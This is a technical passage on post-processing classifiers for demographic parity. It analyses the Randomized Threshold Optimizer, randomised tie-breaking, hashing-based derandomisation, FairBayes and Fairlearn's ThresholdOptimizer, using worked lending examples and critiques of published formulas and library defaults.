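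Lowering both multipliers by the same amount leaves the adjustment unchanged and reduces the middle term. If the slack is positive, one of them must therefore be zero at the minimum, and the middle term equals $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}|\theta_k|$. Each group still needs only one number. If a group's rate is already within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target when $\theta_k = 0$, its adjustment stays at zero. Otherwise, the adjustment is just large enough to bring the rate to the edge of the permitted band.

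Equation 8 of the 2021 paper, which states the function to minimise, has $\varepsilon$ where this formula has $\varepsilon/2$. The correct value is $\varepsilon/2$, which the paper uses in both its constraint and the updates in Algorithm 1. Someone who programmed equation 8 as printed could get twice the permitted gap. In the uniform example with $\rho = 0.3625$, a slack of 0.1 and a width close to zero, the correct function gives rates of 0.4125 and 0.3125, while the printed one gives 0.4625 and 0.2625, a gap of 0.2.

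Under exact parity, we can avoid the trade-off that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic present between the two versions. The covariance version needs no $\rho$ but works only for binary attributes, while the other works for any number of groups but needs $\rho$. If $\rho$ is one of the unknowns, it enters the Lagrangian for all the groups only through the term $-\rho\sum_k n_k\theta_k$, where $n_k$ is the size of group $k$. Unless that sum is zero, some value of $\rho$ makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily low, and the lower bound is useless. So the dual problem is to minimise the average of $\xi_\gamma(f_i - \theta_k)$ over adjustments that satisfy $\sum_k p_k\theta_k = 0$. Expressing the last adjustment in terms of the others leaves an unconstrained problem with $K - 1$ unknowns, for any number of groups. With two groups, it reduces to the covariance version. Neither paper uses this formulation.

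### Fitting the adjustments one applicant at a time

Both papers minimise the function by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from one randomly chosen applicant at a time and takes a small step downhill. For exact parity at a given target rate, one applicant's contribution to the slope is $\rho - h$, so the update for that applicant's group is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha(\rho - h),$$

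where $\alpha$ is the step size. After a certain acceptance, $h = 1$ and the adjustment rises by $\alpha(1-\rho)$, which makes the group's next acceptance harder. After a certain rejection, $h = 0$ and the adjustment falls by $\alpha\rho$. The rises and falls cancel on average when the group's acceptance rate is $\rho$.

In this example, $\rho = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, and the adjustment $\theta$ starts at 0. The first applicant has a score of 0.5, so the rule gives $0.5/0.1 = 5$, clipped to 1, and the adjustment becomes $0 - 0.1 \times (0.4 - 1) = 0.06$. The second applicant, from the same group, has a score of 0.02, so the rule gives $(0.02 - 0.06)/0.1 = -0.4$, clipped to 0, and the adjustment drops to $0.06 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.02$. If $\theta$ had still been 0, the second applicant would have had a 20% chance of acceptance.

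The update does not use the applicant's true label. A bank can therefore fit the adjustments on recent applicants before learning who repays, which may take years. It needs labels only to train and calibrate the original classifier and to compare settings.

The update for the covariance version is $m \leftarrow m + \alpha w h$, where $w$ is the applicant's weight. Accepting someone from A raises $m$, and accepting someone from B lowers it. If an applicant is certain to be rejected ($h = 0$), $m$ does not change.

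RTO updates $\lambda_k$ and $\mu_k$ separately and resets either to zero if it becomes negative:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \left[\lambda_k - \alpha\left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \rho - h\right)\right]^+, \qquad \mu_k \leftarrow \left[\mu_k - \alpha\left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} - \rho + h\right)\right]^+.$$

With no slack, the two multipliers move by equal amounts in opposite directions unless one of them reaches zero, so their difference can change by twice as much as in the single-variable update. Repeating the two steps above with these formulas gives adjustments of 0.06 and then −0.02.

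### How quickly the fit converges

Alabdulmohsin bounds how far the fit is from the minimum after $T$ updates. If the adjustments start at zero, the step size is constant and the bank uses the average of all the adjustments along the way, the expected excess of the objective per applicant is at most

$$\frac{(1+\rho)^2\alpha}{2} + \frac{(1+\gamma)^2K}{2T\alpha}.$$

The first term grows with the step size because larger steps make the adjustments fluctuate more, while the second shrinks because larger steps cover the distance in fewer updates. The bound is smallest at a step size of $\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\rho}\sqrt{K/T}$, where it equals $(1+\gamma)(1+\rho)\sqrt{K/T}$. The paper prints the constant as $2(1+\gamma)/(1+\rho)$, which does not follow from the substitution, but the dependence on $K$ and $T$ is the same. For two groups with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1/3$, the bound is 0.021 after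 10,000 updates and 0.002 after a million. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove the same $O(\sqrt{K/T})$ rate for RTO.

This result is about the objective's value, but a regulator would look at the acceptance rates, which determine its slope. Near the bottom of a shallow curve, the value can be almost right while the slope is still noticeably wrong. The uniform example shows this with the step size from both papers' experiments, $0.1\sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.0014 for 10,000 single-variable updates. Before any update, the acceptance rates at $\gamma = 0.1$ differ by 35 percentage points. For a target rate of 1/3, the expected average adjustments after 10,000 updates give an objective about 0.0011 above the minimum, but acceptance rates of 37.2% and 29.8%, a gap of 7.4 points.

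Most of this gap comes from including the early adjustments in the average, made before the fit had moved far from zero. The final adjustments would give an expected gap of about half a point, with random variation of about 1.4 points because the steps never shrink. The bank can easily fix this by running longer, averaging only the later adjustments or reducing the step size over time. The proof that RTO achieves parity on its training sample requires shrinking steps that satisfy the Robbins–Monro condition, meaning they shrink slowly enough to reach the minimum from anywhere but quickly enough for the noise to die out. Both papers plot an adjustment over one run on the Adult income dataset and report fast convergence.

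*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) minimises a similar smooth convex function to adjust numerical predictions. It replaces plain stochastic gradient descent with a refined version of SGD3, an algorithm by Allen-Zhu, to make the slope itself provably small. Its analysis involves the quantity $\sum_s (1-p_s)/p_s$, where $p_s$ is the population share of group $s$. This is 2 for two equal groups and about 99 when one of two groups makes up 1% of the population. Small groups are harder to fit by random sampling because their members are seldom drawn.

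### Choosing the target rate

RTO guarantees parity on its training sample at any target rate $\rho$, but its accuracy depends on the rate chosen. In the uniform example, setting $\rho$ to the original overall acceptance rate of 1/3 raises the error 2.22 percentage points above that of the single cut-off, while the best rate, 0.375, raises it 2.08 points. The table gives the added error at other rates for a width close to zero. The last column is the average of the two adjustments, weighted by group size.

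| Target rate | Added error (percentage points) | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 2.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.333 | 2.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.350 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.375 | 2.08 | 0 |
| 0.400 | 2.13 | −0.04 |
| 0.450 | 2.53 | −0.12 |
| 0.500 | 3.33 | −0.20 |

The added error is $0.0208 + 0.8(\rho - 0.375)^2$, so it rises very little when $\rho$ is slightly off the best rate of 0.375. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic try five values of $\rho$, which are the share of positive labels in the data and that share plus or minus 0.05 and 0.1. In the uniform example the share is 0.4, so the grid runs from 0.3 to 0.5. The grid values nearest the best rate, 0.35 and 0.4, give an error only 0.05 percentage points above the minimum.

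By the balance condition, raising the target rate would reduce the error if the average adjustment is above zero, and lowering it would if the average is below zero. This check needs no labels, but it relies on the scores being accurate. Comparing error rates on a validation set doesn't require accurate scores, but sampling noise can easily hide a difference of 0.05 points.

A grid centred on the share of positive labels can also fail badly. Suppose two groups are identical, with $\eta$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 in each. The classifier accepts nobody, which satisfies parity and gives an error of 20%. The share of positive labels is 0.2, so the lowest target rate in the grid is 0.1. With exact parity, RTO would have to accept a tenth of each group, all of them more likely to default than to repay, and the error would rise to 22.4%. The covariance version would change nothing. This situation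 is plausible whenever positives are rare, as in fraud detection or screening for an uncommon disease. Adding the classifier's original acceptance rate to the grid would prevent this failure.

### Data and software

The sample used to fit the adjustments should be separate from the data that trained the classifier. A flexible model's scores usually lie closer to −1 and 1 for its training cases than for new applicants, so adjustments fitted to the training scores could meet the target rate on the training data but miss it on new applicants.

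Alabdulmohsin and Lucic split the data not used to train the classifier into three equal parts. They fit the adjustments on one, choose $\gamma$ and $\rho$ on another and measure the results on the third. They try widths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with each of the five target rates, for a total of 25 combinations. In the 2020 experiments, Alabdulmohsin used a single width of 0.01. He trained the classifiers on 60% of the data, calibrated their probabilities on 20% and tested on the rest.

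Alabdulmohsin and Lucic released their code, and the company Holistic AI includes a version in its Python library. The library's guide to the method, *Randomized Threshold Optimizer (RTO)*, gives the same updates and prediction rule as the 2021 paper. But the library's code, published as *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.postprocessing.ml_debiaser.transformer*, differs from the paper in ways that affect the results.

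The default width is 1, which is five times the largest value in the authors' grid and half of the whole score range. The function has no argument for a target rate, so the user cannot set one. The defaults also include 10,000 stochastic steps in batches of 256 and 1,000 passes of full gradient descent, which uses every applicant at once and so avoids the sampling noise of single-applicant updates.

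For yes-or-no decisions, `fit` only sets up the algorithm. `transform` does the fitting, using the cases the user passes in for a decision. A developer who calls `fit` on one sample and `transform` on another will therefore get adjustments fitted to the second. This doesn't leak labels, because the fitting uses none. But parity is then measured on the same sample used for fitting, so it gives no evidence of how the adjustments would perform on new people. An applicant's outcome can also depend on who else is in the batch.

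The last difference is in the final decision. RTO accepts an applicant with probability $h$, whereas the library's code accepts only applicants whose adjusted value is above 0.5. This puts a fixed cut-off in the middle of the interval where RTO would decide at random. The fitting makes the average of $h$ equal across groups, but the shares above 0.5 can still differ. In the uniform example with a width of 1 and a target rate of 0.2, the fixed cut-off would accept 19.7% of A and 16.1% of B. If a model gave everyone in a group the same score, a target rate of 1/3 would give each of them $h = 1/3$, and the fixed cut-off would reject them all. The function also returns the adjusted values, so a developer who wants the method as published can use them to make the random draws.

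## Random decisions near the threshold

A cut-off can produce only certain acceptance rates. Suppose 15% of a group have scores above some value, and another 30% have exactly that value. A cut-off just above the value accepts 15% of the group and one just below it accepts 45%, so no cut-off gives the 25% that a bank might need for parity. The bank can reach 25% only by treating tied applicants differently, for instance by accepting each with probability 1/3.

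### Where ties come from

Some models produce very few distinct scores. Both RTO papers test one such model, a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 10$. It estimates an applicant's chance of repaying as the share of the ten most similar training cases that repaid. This share can take only 11 values, so any large group will have tied scores.

Neural networks often give scores very close to −1 or 1. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic blame this for the failure of two methods without random decisions on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. This explanation is only partly convincing, because close scores are not necessarily tied. A cut-off with enough decimal places can separate 0.9991 from 0.9993, although one of the two methods searched for its parameter in steps of 0.01. Rounding does create exact ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, a network's probability becomes exactly 1 once its raw output exceeds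 about 17. Applying the cut-off to the raw output, which ranks people in the same order, often avoids these ties.

### The three-point example

In 2020 Alabdulmohsin gave an example in which the optimal constrained rule needs random decisions. The 2021 paper repeats it with a different answer. The population has three kinds of applicant and two groups:

| $x$ | $\eta(x)$ | Share of population | Part in group 1 | Part in group 0 |
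|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

Group 1 makes up 7/12 of the population and group 0 the other 5/12. Any decision about an applicant at $x = 0$ is wrong half the time, so no rule can have an error below 1/6, even without a fairness constraint. To achieve 1/6, the bank must accept everyone at $x = 1$ and reject everyone at $x = -1$. It then accepts $(1/6)/(5/12) = 2/5$ of group 0. If it accepts applicants at $x = 0$ with probability $q$, it accepts $4q/7$ of group 1. Parity requires $4q/7 = 2/5$, so $q = 7/10$.

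The 2021 paper gives $q = 7/10$, but the 2020 paper gives $q = 1/2$. With $q = 1/2$ the bank would accept 28.6% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. This value also fails the 2020 paper's covariance condition, because the covariance is $1/6 - (1/3)(7/12) = -1/36$ instead of 0. At $q = 7/10$ the covariance is $7/30 - (2/5)(7/12) = 0$.

A deterministic rule can accept none, 3/7, 4/7 or all of group 1, and none, 2/5, 3/5 or all of group 0. The acceptance rates are equal only if the bank accepts nobody, with an error of 1/3, or everybody, with an error of 2/3. Random decisions therefore halve the lowest achievable error, from 1/3 to 1/6. Rejecting everyone remains the best deterministic rule until the permitted gap between the rates reaches 12/70, or about 17 percentage points. The bank can then accept everyone at $x = 0$, because 12/70 is the difference between 4/7 of group 1 and 2/5 of group 0.

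The covariance version of Alabdulmohsin's method finds the optimal rule exactly. With $\gamma = 0.1$, its adjustments are −0.07 for group 1 and 0.098 for group 0. An applicant from group 1 at $x = 0$ has a score of 0, so the clipped linear rule accepts them with probability $(0 + 0.07)/0.1 = 0.7$.

### How much accuracy random decisions can gain

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, prove that the most accurate parity rule needs random decisions at no more than one value of $\eta$ per group. They also prove that, when $\eta$ takes finitely many values, the lowest error at a given common rate is a convex, piecewise linear function of that rate. Its slope changes only at rates that one of the groups can reach with a plain cut-off, so one of these rates (or 0 or 1) is always optimal. With two groups, only one therefore needs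 random decisions, which is group 1 in the three-point example.

Their example has two groups of equal size. Everyone in one group has $\eta = 3/4$, while half of the other group has $\eta = 1/2$ and half has $\eta = 0$. The lowest error without a constraint is 1/4. A deterministic rule with equal acceptance rates must accept everyone or nobody, and either choice has an error of 1/2. Accepting a random half of the first group and everyone in the second with $\eta = 1/2$ also keeps the rates equal, but has an error of 3/8. Randomisation therefore reduces the error added by the parity constraint from 1/4 to 1/8.

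Random decisions can be strictly better, but Agarwal and Deshpande give no general formula for the gain and no experiments. Their result does imply a limit on how much random decisions matter. With two groups, the bank can round the one probability that is neither 0 nor 1 in whichever direction does not raise the error. This gives a deterministic rule that is at least as accurate as the best exact-parity rule, with a parity gap smaller than the tied applicants' share of their group. If no more than 0.1% of a group share any one score, a bank that does not randomise needs less than 0.1 percentage points of slack to match the optimal accuracy. Random decisions can matter much more when scores are coarse and the constraint is strict.

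### What the smoothing adds

In these examples the random decisions happen at a single score, and Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper also allows them only there. The fitted rule makes them across the whole interval from $\theta$ to $\theta + \gamma$, even when no scores tie, as a by-product of the quadratic term. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic argue that $\gamma$ cannot be zero because optimality may require random decisions, but ties alone do not require an interval. A bank could use a sharp cut-off and calculate the tied applicants' probability of approval directly, by subtracting the share above the cut-off from the target rate and dividing the result by the share exactly at the cut-off.

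The fitted rule loses some accuracy in the interval because it accepts some people there in place of others with higher scores. At a fixed target rate, the rule minimises the sum of the quadratic term and the accuracy term, so the loss in accuracy cannot exceed the reduction in the quadratic term. That reduction is at most $\frac{\gamma}{2}$ times the average of $h(1-h)$. Since $h(1-h)$ never exceeds 1/4, the added error is at most $\gamma/8$ times the share of applicants in the interval.

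When scores vary smoothly, that share is itself roughly proportional to $\gamma$, so the added error grows as $\gamma^2$. If the density of scores near a group's cut-off is a constant $d$, the group's error rises by $d\gamma^2/24$. In the uniform example, $d$ is 1/2 in group A and 5/6 in group B, so the overall error rises by $\gamma^2/36$. The table shows this increase at the best target rate, 0.375.

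| Width $\gamma$ | Applicants in the interval | Added error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 3.3% | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 65% | 2.75 |

Parity itself adds 2.08 points in this example. Smoothing adds a negligible amount by comparison at the widths Alabdulmohsin and Lucic try, which go up to 0.2. A width of 1, the default in the Holistic AI library, would add more than parity does if the bank made the random draws as the paper describes.

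The covariance version loses slightly more because its common rate also drops. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the drop adds about 0.08 points to the 0.03 in the table. Adding $\gamma/2$ to every score before fitting would centre the interval on the cut-off and remove this extra loss.

When scores are coarse, smoothing need not make the rule worse. The scores of a ten-neighbour classifier are 0.2 apart on the scale of $f$, so an interval no wider than 0.2 contains at most one of them. The fitted rule then makes random decisions at one score per group, as the best rule at that target rate does. Suppose the tied applicants in the opening example each have four repaying neighbours out of ten, so their score is −0.2. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and an adjustment of −0.233, the rule accepts them with probability 1/3.

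A very narrow interval makes the acceptance rate sensitive to small errors in the adjustment when many people's scores fall within it. An error of 0.002 would change these people's probability of acceptance by 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.1$, but by 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.01$. If they make up 30% of the group, the error would move the group's acceptance rate by 6 points at the narrower width.

### Identical applicants, different answers

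Random decisions can give different answers to two applicants with identical records, or to one applicant who applies twice. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) add that random classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that people can exploit them by trying again. If a random spam filter stops a given message 99% of the time, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect a few to arrive.

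Reapplying would also undo parity. In the three-point example, only members of group 1 face a random decision. If those the bank rejected at $x = 0$ kept reapplying, group 1's acceptance rate would rise from 40% towards 57%, while group 0's would stay at 40%.

The bank can prevent this by giving each person one fixed draw. It could feed the applicant's tax number and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but never changes. It would then accept the applicant if this number is below $h$. Two identical applicants could still get different answers, but neither could gain by reapplying.

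Cotter and colleagues analyse a version that hashes the applicant's features. They prove that acceptance rates and similar averages stay close to those of the random rule if the cases are spread over many distinct combinations of features. They also prove a limit on how closely any deterministic rule that uses only the features can match a random one. The limit is the share of cases with identical features, multiplied by the smaller of their probabilities of acceptance and rejection. For group 1 in the three-point example this is $4/7 \times 3/10 = 12/70$, the same 17-point gap as before. Hashing $x$ would not help, because everyone at $x = 0$ would get the same number. The bank needs to hash something that differs between these applicants, such as their tax numbers.

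A lender can also break ties using information that the score leaves out. Two applicants with four repaying neighbours each may differ in income or credit history, and a second model could use these to rank them. This improves accuracy if the extra features predict repayment. If they do not, the choice is arbitrary but no longer random, and it could repeatedly disadvantage the same people, such as those in certain postcodes.

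Rounding every probability to the nearer of 0 and 1 is simpler, but it can badly distort acceptance rates. If every applicant had a probability of 0.51, the rounded rule would accept them all. Cotter and colleagues compared rounding with hashing on six datasets, using random mixtures of three to five linear models, and rounding did poorly on three of them. On data about law students taking the bar exam, rounding changed the gap in true positive rates by 0.11 on the test set, compared with 0.03 for hashing.

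In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend a form of rounding for users who need deterministic decisions. They smooth the problem with an entropy term of weight $\tau$, which plays the same role as $\gamma$, and argue that a small $\tau$ already makes the rule nearly deterministic, but this doesn't hold at a tie. In the three-point example, a strict parity constraint keeps the probability at $x = 0$ near 0.7 however small $\tau$ is. Rounding would accept everyone at $x = 0$ and leave the 17-point gap.

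### Treating similar people similarly

A fixed draw gives each person a consistent answer, but it can still give different answers to people who are almost alike. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that feature hashing can be nearly as bad as possible in this respect. They construct populations in which any two people, however similar, get different decisions about half the time.

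The bank can avoid this with a shared draw, picking one number for everybody and accepting those whose $h$ is at least that number. People with the same $h$ then always get the same decision, but acceptance rates depend heavily on the draw. With probability 0.7 the bank would accept everyone at $x = 0$, and otherwise it would accept none of them. The rates would therefore be equal only on average over many draws, and the bank makes just one. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose a locality-sensitive hash, which usually gives similar people the same number.

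The interval also helps similar people get similar treatment. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) criticise rules that give everyone between two cut-offs the same chance, as an earlier method for equalised odds does. In their credit example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance. They replace the constant chance between the cut-offs with one that changes continuously, and at a limited rate, with the score.

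RTO's rule already has this property, with a maximum slope of $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.1$, if two members of a group have estimated repayment probabilities half a percentage point apart, their chances of acceptance differ by at most 10 points. A sharp cut-off could accept one and reject the other. A bank might therefore keep the interval even when no scores tie, even though this slightly reduces accuracy.

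### The case for lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that some decisions should be random. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to a scarce good should have equal chances of getting it, and that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a slightly smaller chance rather than none. Jain and colleagues add that scores are uncertain, since equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, and that anyone who applies a deterministic rule treats the scores as more certain than they are.

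A target rate makes acceptances scarce within each group, so Broome's argument applies naturally to tied applicants. It only partly supports RTO's interval, because applicants below the interval have no chance, whereas Broome would give some chance to anyone with a claim. It is also unclear whether an applicant who will probably default has any claim to a loan.

Jain and colleagues also worry about many organisations rejecting the same people. They report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring tools. Suppose three banks used the rule from the three-point example. If they shared one fixed draw per person, 30% of applicants at $x = 0$ would be rejected by all three. If each bank used its own secret key, the draws would be independent and 2.7% would be rejected by all three. But about 56% of group 1 could then get a loan from at least one bank, compared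 with 40% of group 0, even though every bank satisfied parity.

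## Fitted adjustments and direct threshold search

For exact parity at a given target rate $\rho$, a bank can get almost the same rule as RTO without gradient steps by sorting the scores in each group and accepting the top share $\rho$. As the randomisation width shrinks to zero, RTO's objective becomes a standard formula for a quantile, and the two procedures give the same rule.

### The quantile inside the objective

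When $\gamma$ goes to zero, the smoothed hinge $\xi_\gamma(w)$ loses its curved part and becomes $\max(0, w)$. With no slack, the function for one group is then

$$F(\theta) = \rho\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0, f_i - \theta).$$

As $\theta$ increases, the first term rises at rate $\rho$ and the second falls at a rate equal to the share of the group scoring above $\theta$. The function therefore falls while that share is greater than $\rho$ and rises once it is smaller, so its minimum is at the cut-off that accepts the top $\rho$ of the group.

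Statisticians use the same function, up to a constant, to estimate quantiles. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the quantile loss charges $\tau(f-\theta)$ for a score above $\theta$ and $(1-\tau)(\theta-f)$ for a score below it. With $\tau = 1-\rho$, both cases equal

$$\max(0, f-\theta) - \rho(f-\theta).$$

The average of this over the group is $F(\theta)$ minus $\rho$ times the average score, and the average score does not depend on $\theta$.

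The four applicants from the earlier derivation have scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.25 and −0.4, and the target rate is 0.5. $F$ falls from 0.2875 at $\theta = 0$ to 0.225 at $\theta = 0.25$, stays flat until 0.3 and then rises. Any cut-off on the flat stretch accepts the first two applicants. RTO makes the same decisions for any width $\gamma$ up to 0.05, because the interval from $\theta$ to $\theta+\gamma$ then fits between the second and third scores. A width of 0.1 is too large to fit, which is why the second and third applicants had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

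In a large group, the interval nearly always contains at least one person. If 10,000 scores are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, adjacent scores are 0.0002 apart, and an interval of width 0.01 contains about 50 people. RTO decides at random for all of them, while a sort accepts the 25 with the highest scores.

If many people are tied at the cut-off score, $\theta$ converges to that score, and the ratio $(f-\theta)/\gamma$ converges to their probability of acceptance. A bank that sorts people by score instead has to work out this probability by counting, as in the previous section.

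The order of the scores alone determines who falls above a quantile. With exact parity and a fixed $\rho$, a bank could apply any strictly increasing function to one group's scores and still accept the same people by sorting. Calibration matters only when the bank uses slack, which depends on where the score crosses zero, or sets $\rho$ by comparing adjustments between groups.

### A closed form with slack

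With a slack of $\varepsilon$ and a width close to zero, the function for one group gains a term:

$$\rho\theta + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}|\theta| + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0, f_i-\theta).$$

Let $r(\theta)$ be the share of the group scoring above $\theta$, so $r(0)$ is the group's original acceptance rate. The slope is $\rho + \varepsilon/2 - r(\theta)$ for positive $\theta$ and $\rho - \varepsilon/2 - r(\theta)$ for negative $\theta$. Ignoring ties, these slopes give the rule stated earlier. If $r(0)$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\rho$, the function does not fall in either direction from zero, so the group keeps its original decisions. Otherwise, the function falls in one direction until the group's rate reaches $\rho - \varepsilon/2$ or $\rho + \varepsilon/2$, whichever is closer to $r(0)$.

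Now let $a$ be the cut-off that accepts the top $\rho+\varepsilon/2$ of the group and $b$ the cut-off that accepts the top $\rho-\varepsilon/2$. Since $a$ is never larger than $b$, both cases reduce to

$$\theta = \text{the median of } a,\ 0 \text{ and } b.$$

Adding a third group, C, to the uniform example shows the effect. All three groups are the same size, and $\eta$ in group C is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.75. With $\rho = 0.3625$ and a slack of 0.1, the permitted band is 0.3125 to 0.4125.

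| Group | Range of $\eta$ | Original rate | Adjustment | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.4125 |
| B | 0 to 0.6 | 0.167 | −0.175 | 0.3125 |
| C | 0 to 0.75 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

Nobody in group C gets a different decision. Exact parity at its best common rate, 0.362, would change the decision for 2.8% of them.

The adjustments in the table average zero, so by the balance condition 0.3625 is also the best target rate for this slack. The bank can use the same condition to find this rate directly. It sorts each group's scores once, tries a value of $\rho$, computes the adjustments and moves $\rho$ up or down according to the sign of their weighted average. This average never rises as $\rho$ increases, so repeatedly halving the range finds the best rate. For each trial value of $\rho$, the median formula shows which groups' rates end up at the edge of the band.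 If the scores are accurate, the method works without labels for any number of groups and any slack, including approximate parity among many groups, which Zeng and colleagues left for later work.

Slack gives less freedom than it appears to when $\rho$ is badly chosen. Suppose two groups have original rates of 0.30 and 0.36 and the permitted gap is 0.1. The classifier already complies, but RTO with $\rho = 0.2$ would lower both rates to 0.25.

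### One unknown for two groups

Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem in FairBayes, their 2022 algorithm, which is based on their formula for two groups. The cut-offs are $1/2 + t/(2p_A)$ for A and $1/2 - t/(2p_B)$ for B, so $t$ is the only unknown. FairBayes first checks the gap at $t = 0$ and leaves the classifier unchanged if the gap is within the slack. Otherwise it adjusts $t$ until the gap in the sample reaches the slack. It can do this by bisection because the difference between A's rate and B's never increases with $t$.

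In the original uniform example with two groups, the gap is $1/3 - 8t/3$, so a slack of 0.1 gives $t = 0.0875$. Halving the range from 0 to 0.5 twenty times locates $t$ to within a millionth.

Alabdulmohsin's covariance version fits the same unknown on a different scale. Its adjustments are $mp_B$ and $-mp_A$, and substituting $m = t/(p_Ap_B)$ turns them into $t/p_A$ and $-t/p_B$, which are the FairBayes cut-offs on the scale of $f$. The function it minimises has slope $-p_Ap_B(r_A - r_B)$, a constant times the gap between the acceptance rates. Alabdulmohsin's method finds the minimum by descent, while FairBayes solves directly for the point where the slope is zero. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) describes the optimal rule as the unconstrained boundary $2\eta-1$ shifted by a multiplier times a weight, a form that covers both methods.

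The two methods differ on ties. The rule in the theorem behind FairBayes randomises at the cut-offs, but the algorithm always accepts above them and rejects at or below them, so it can miss parity by a wide margin. In the three-point example from the previous section, FairBayes at $t = 0$ rejects everyone at $x = 0$, which gives acceptance rates of 0 and 40%. Moving $t$ towards parity by any amount accepts them all and gives 57% and 40%. With no slack, the published formula picks $t = 0$ and leaves the entire 40-point gap. The Fair Plug-in Rule, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024 for a wider range of criteria, also searches over one parameter and makes deterministic decisions.

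*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) adds tie-breaking probabilities to the same cut-offs. For each $t$, the gap depends on how the tied applicants are treated, and randomising their decisions can achieve any gap between the lowest and highest possible values. In the three-point example at $t = 0$, these values are −40 and +17 points, so the bank can achieve a gap of zero, which is exact parity.

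*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) keeps the FairBayes search but changes the model that supplies the scores. Sakata and Fukuchi show that relaxing the fairness limit recovers accuracy more efficiently when cases lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, therefore trains the network to place its internal representation of each case near that boundary. The boundary depends on the representation, so training nests one optimisation problem inside another.

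Once the network is trained, a new slack requires only another binary search, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations for $n$ cases. Plain FairBayes and RTO can also change the slack without retraining. Sakata and Fukuchi add a model designed for such changes, so a bank that only rents its model cannot use their method.

### Searching along ROC curves

Hardt and colleagues search over error rates instead of scores. A group's ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. A bank that chooses randomly between two cut-offs can also reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on the curve. All such points form the convex hull of the curve, and each group has its own hull.

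For equal opportunity, the bank needs one point per group with the same true positive rate. The lowest achievable cost is a convex function of that rate, so Hardt and colleagues use a ternary search. It compares the cost at two trial rates and discards the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum. If the ROC curves are continuous, one fixed cut-off per group is enough.

The open-source Python library Fairlearn implements a version of this search as `ThresholdOptimizer` and extends it to statistical parity. By default it tries 1,000 acceptance rates between 0 and 1, applying the same rate to every group. For each rate it computes the accuracy in every group, weights the results by group size, and keeps the rate with the highest total. The user therefore does not supply $\rho$ but does need labelled data.

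The choice of rate is noisy because it depends on sampled labels. In a sample of 10,000 applicants from the uniform example, moving the common rate from 0.375 to 0.4 changes about 250 decisions and adds 5 mistakes on average, with random variation of about 16. The search will therefore often miss the best rate by a few percentage points, but a miss of this size reduces accuracy only slightly.

To make the groups match exactly, `ThresholdOptimizer` usually mixes two cut-offs. In an example from Fairlearn's guide, the task is to predict whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, with equal true positive rates for women and men. A woman with a score above 0.110 gets a positive prediction, and one with a score between 0.096 and 0.110 gets it with probability 0.371. That interval is 0.014 wide, or 0.028 on RTO's scale, which is twice as long. This is similar to RTO's narrower settings,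 but RTO would raise the probability steadily across the interval, whereas `ThresholdOptimizer` keeps it constant.

A hull can also correct scores that are in the wrong order, which a sort cannot do. Suppose the top fifth of a group all score 0.3 and half of them repay, while the next fifth all score 0.1 and 60% of them repay. At a target rate of 20%, a sort accepts the first set, and 50% of those accepted repay. A search over the hull mixes a cut-off above both sets with one below both, so it accepts half of each set, and 55% of those accepted repay.

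A threshold search can add much more error when it receives only yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. In the uniform example, a bank with only decisions would have to reverse some of them at random, and parity would add 8.33 percentage points of error instead of 2.08. According to the Fairlearn reference page, versions before 0.7 used only the output of the model's `predict` method, which for an ordinary classifier is a yes-or-no decision. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic cite version 0.4.6 for their comparison with Hardt and colleagues, so unless they passed in the scores some other way, they compared RTO with a search that had much less information.

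For most of its history `ThresholdOptimizer` enforced only exact equality. Version 0.13.0 added a tolerance for every criterion except equalised odds.

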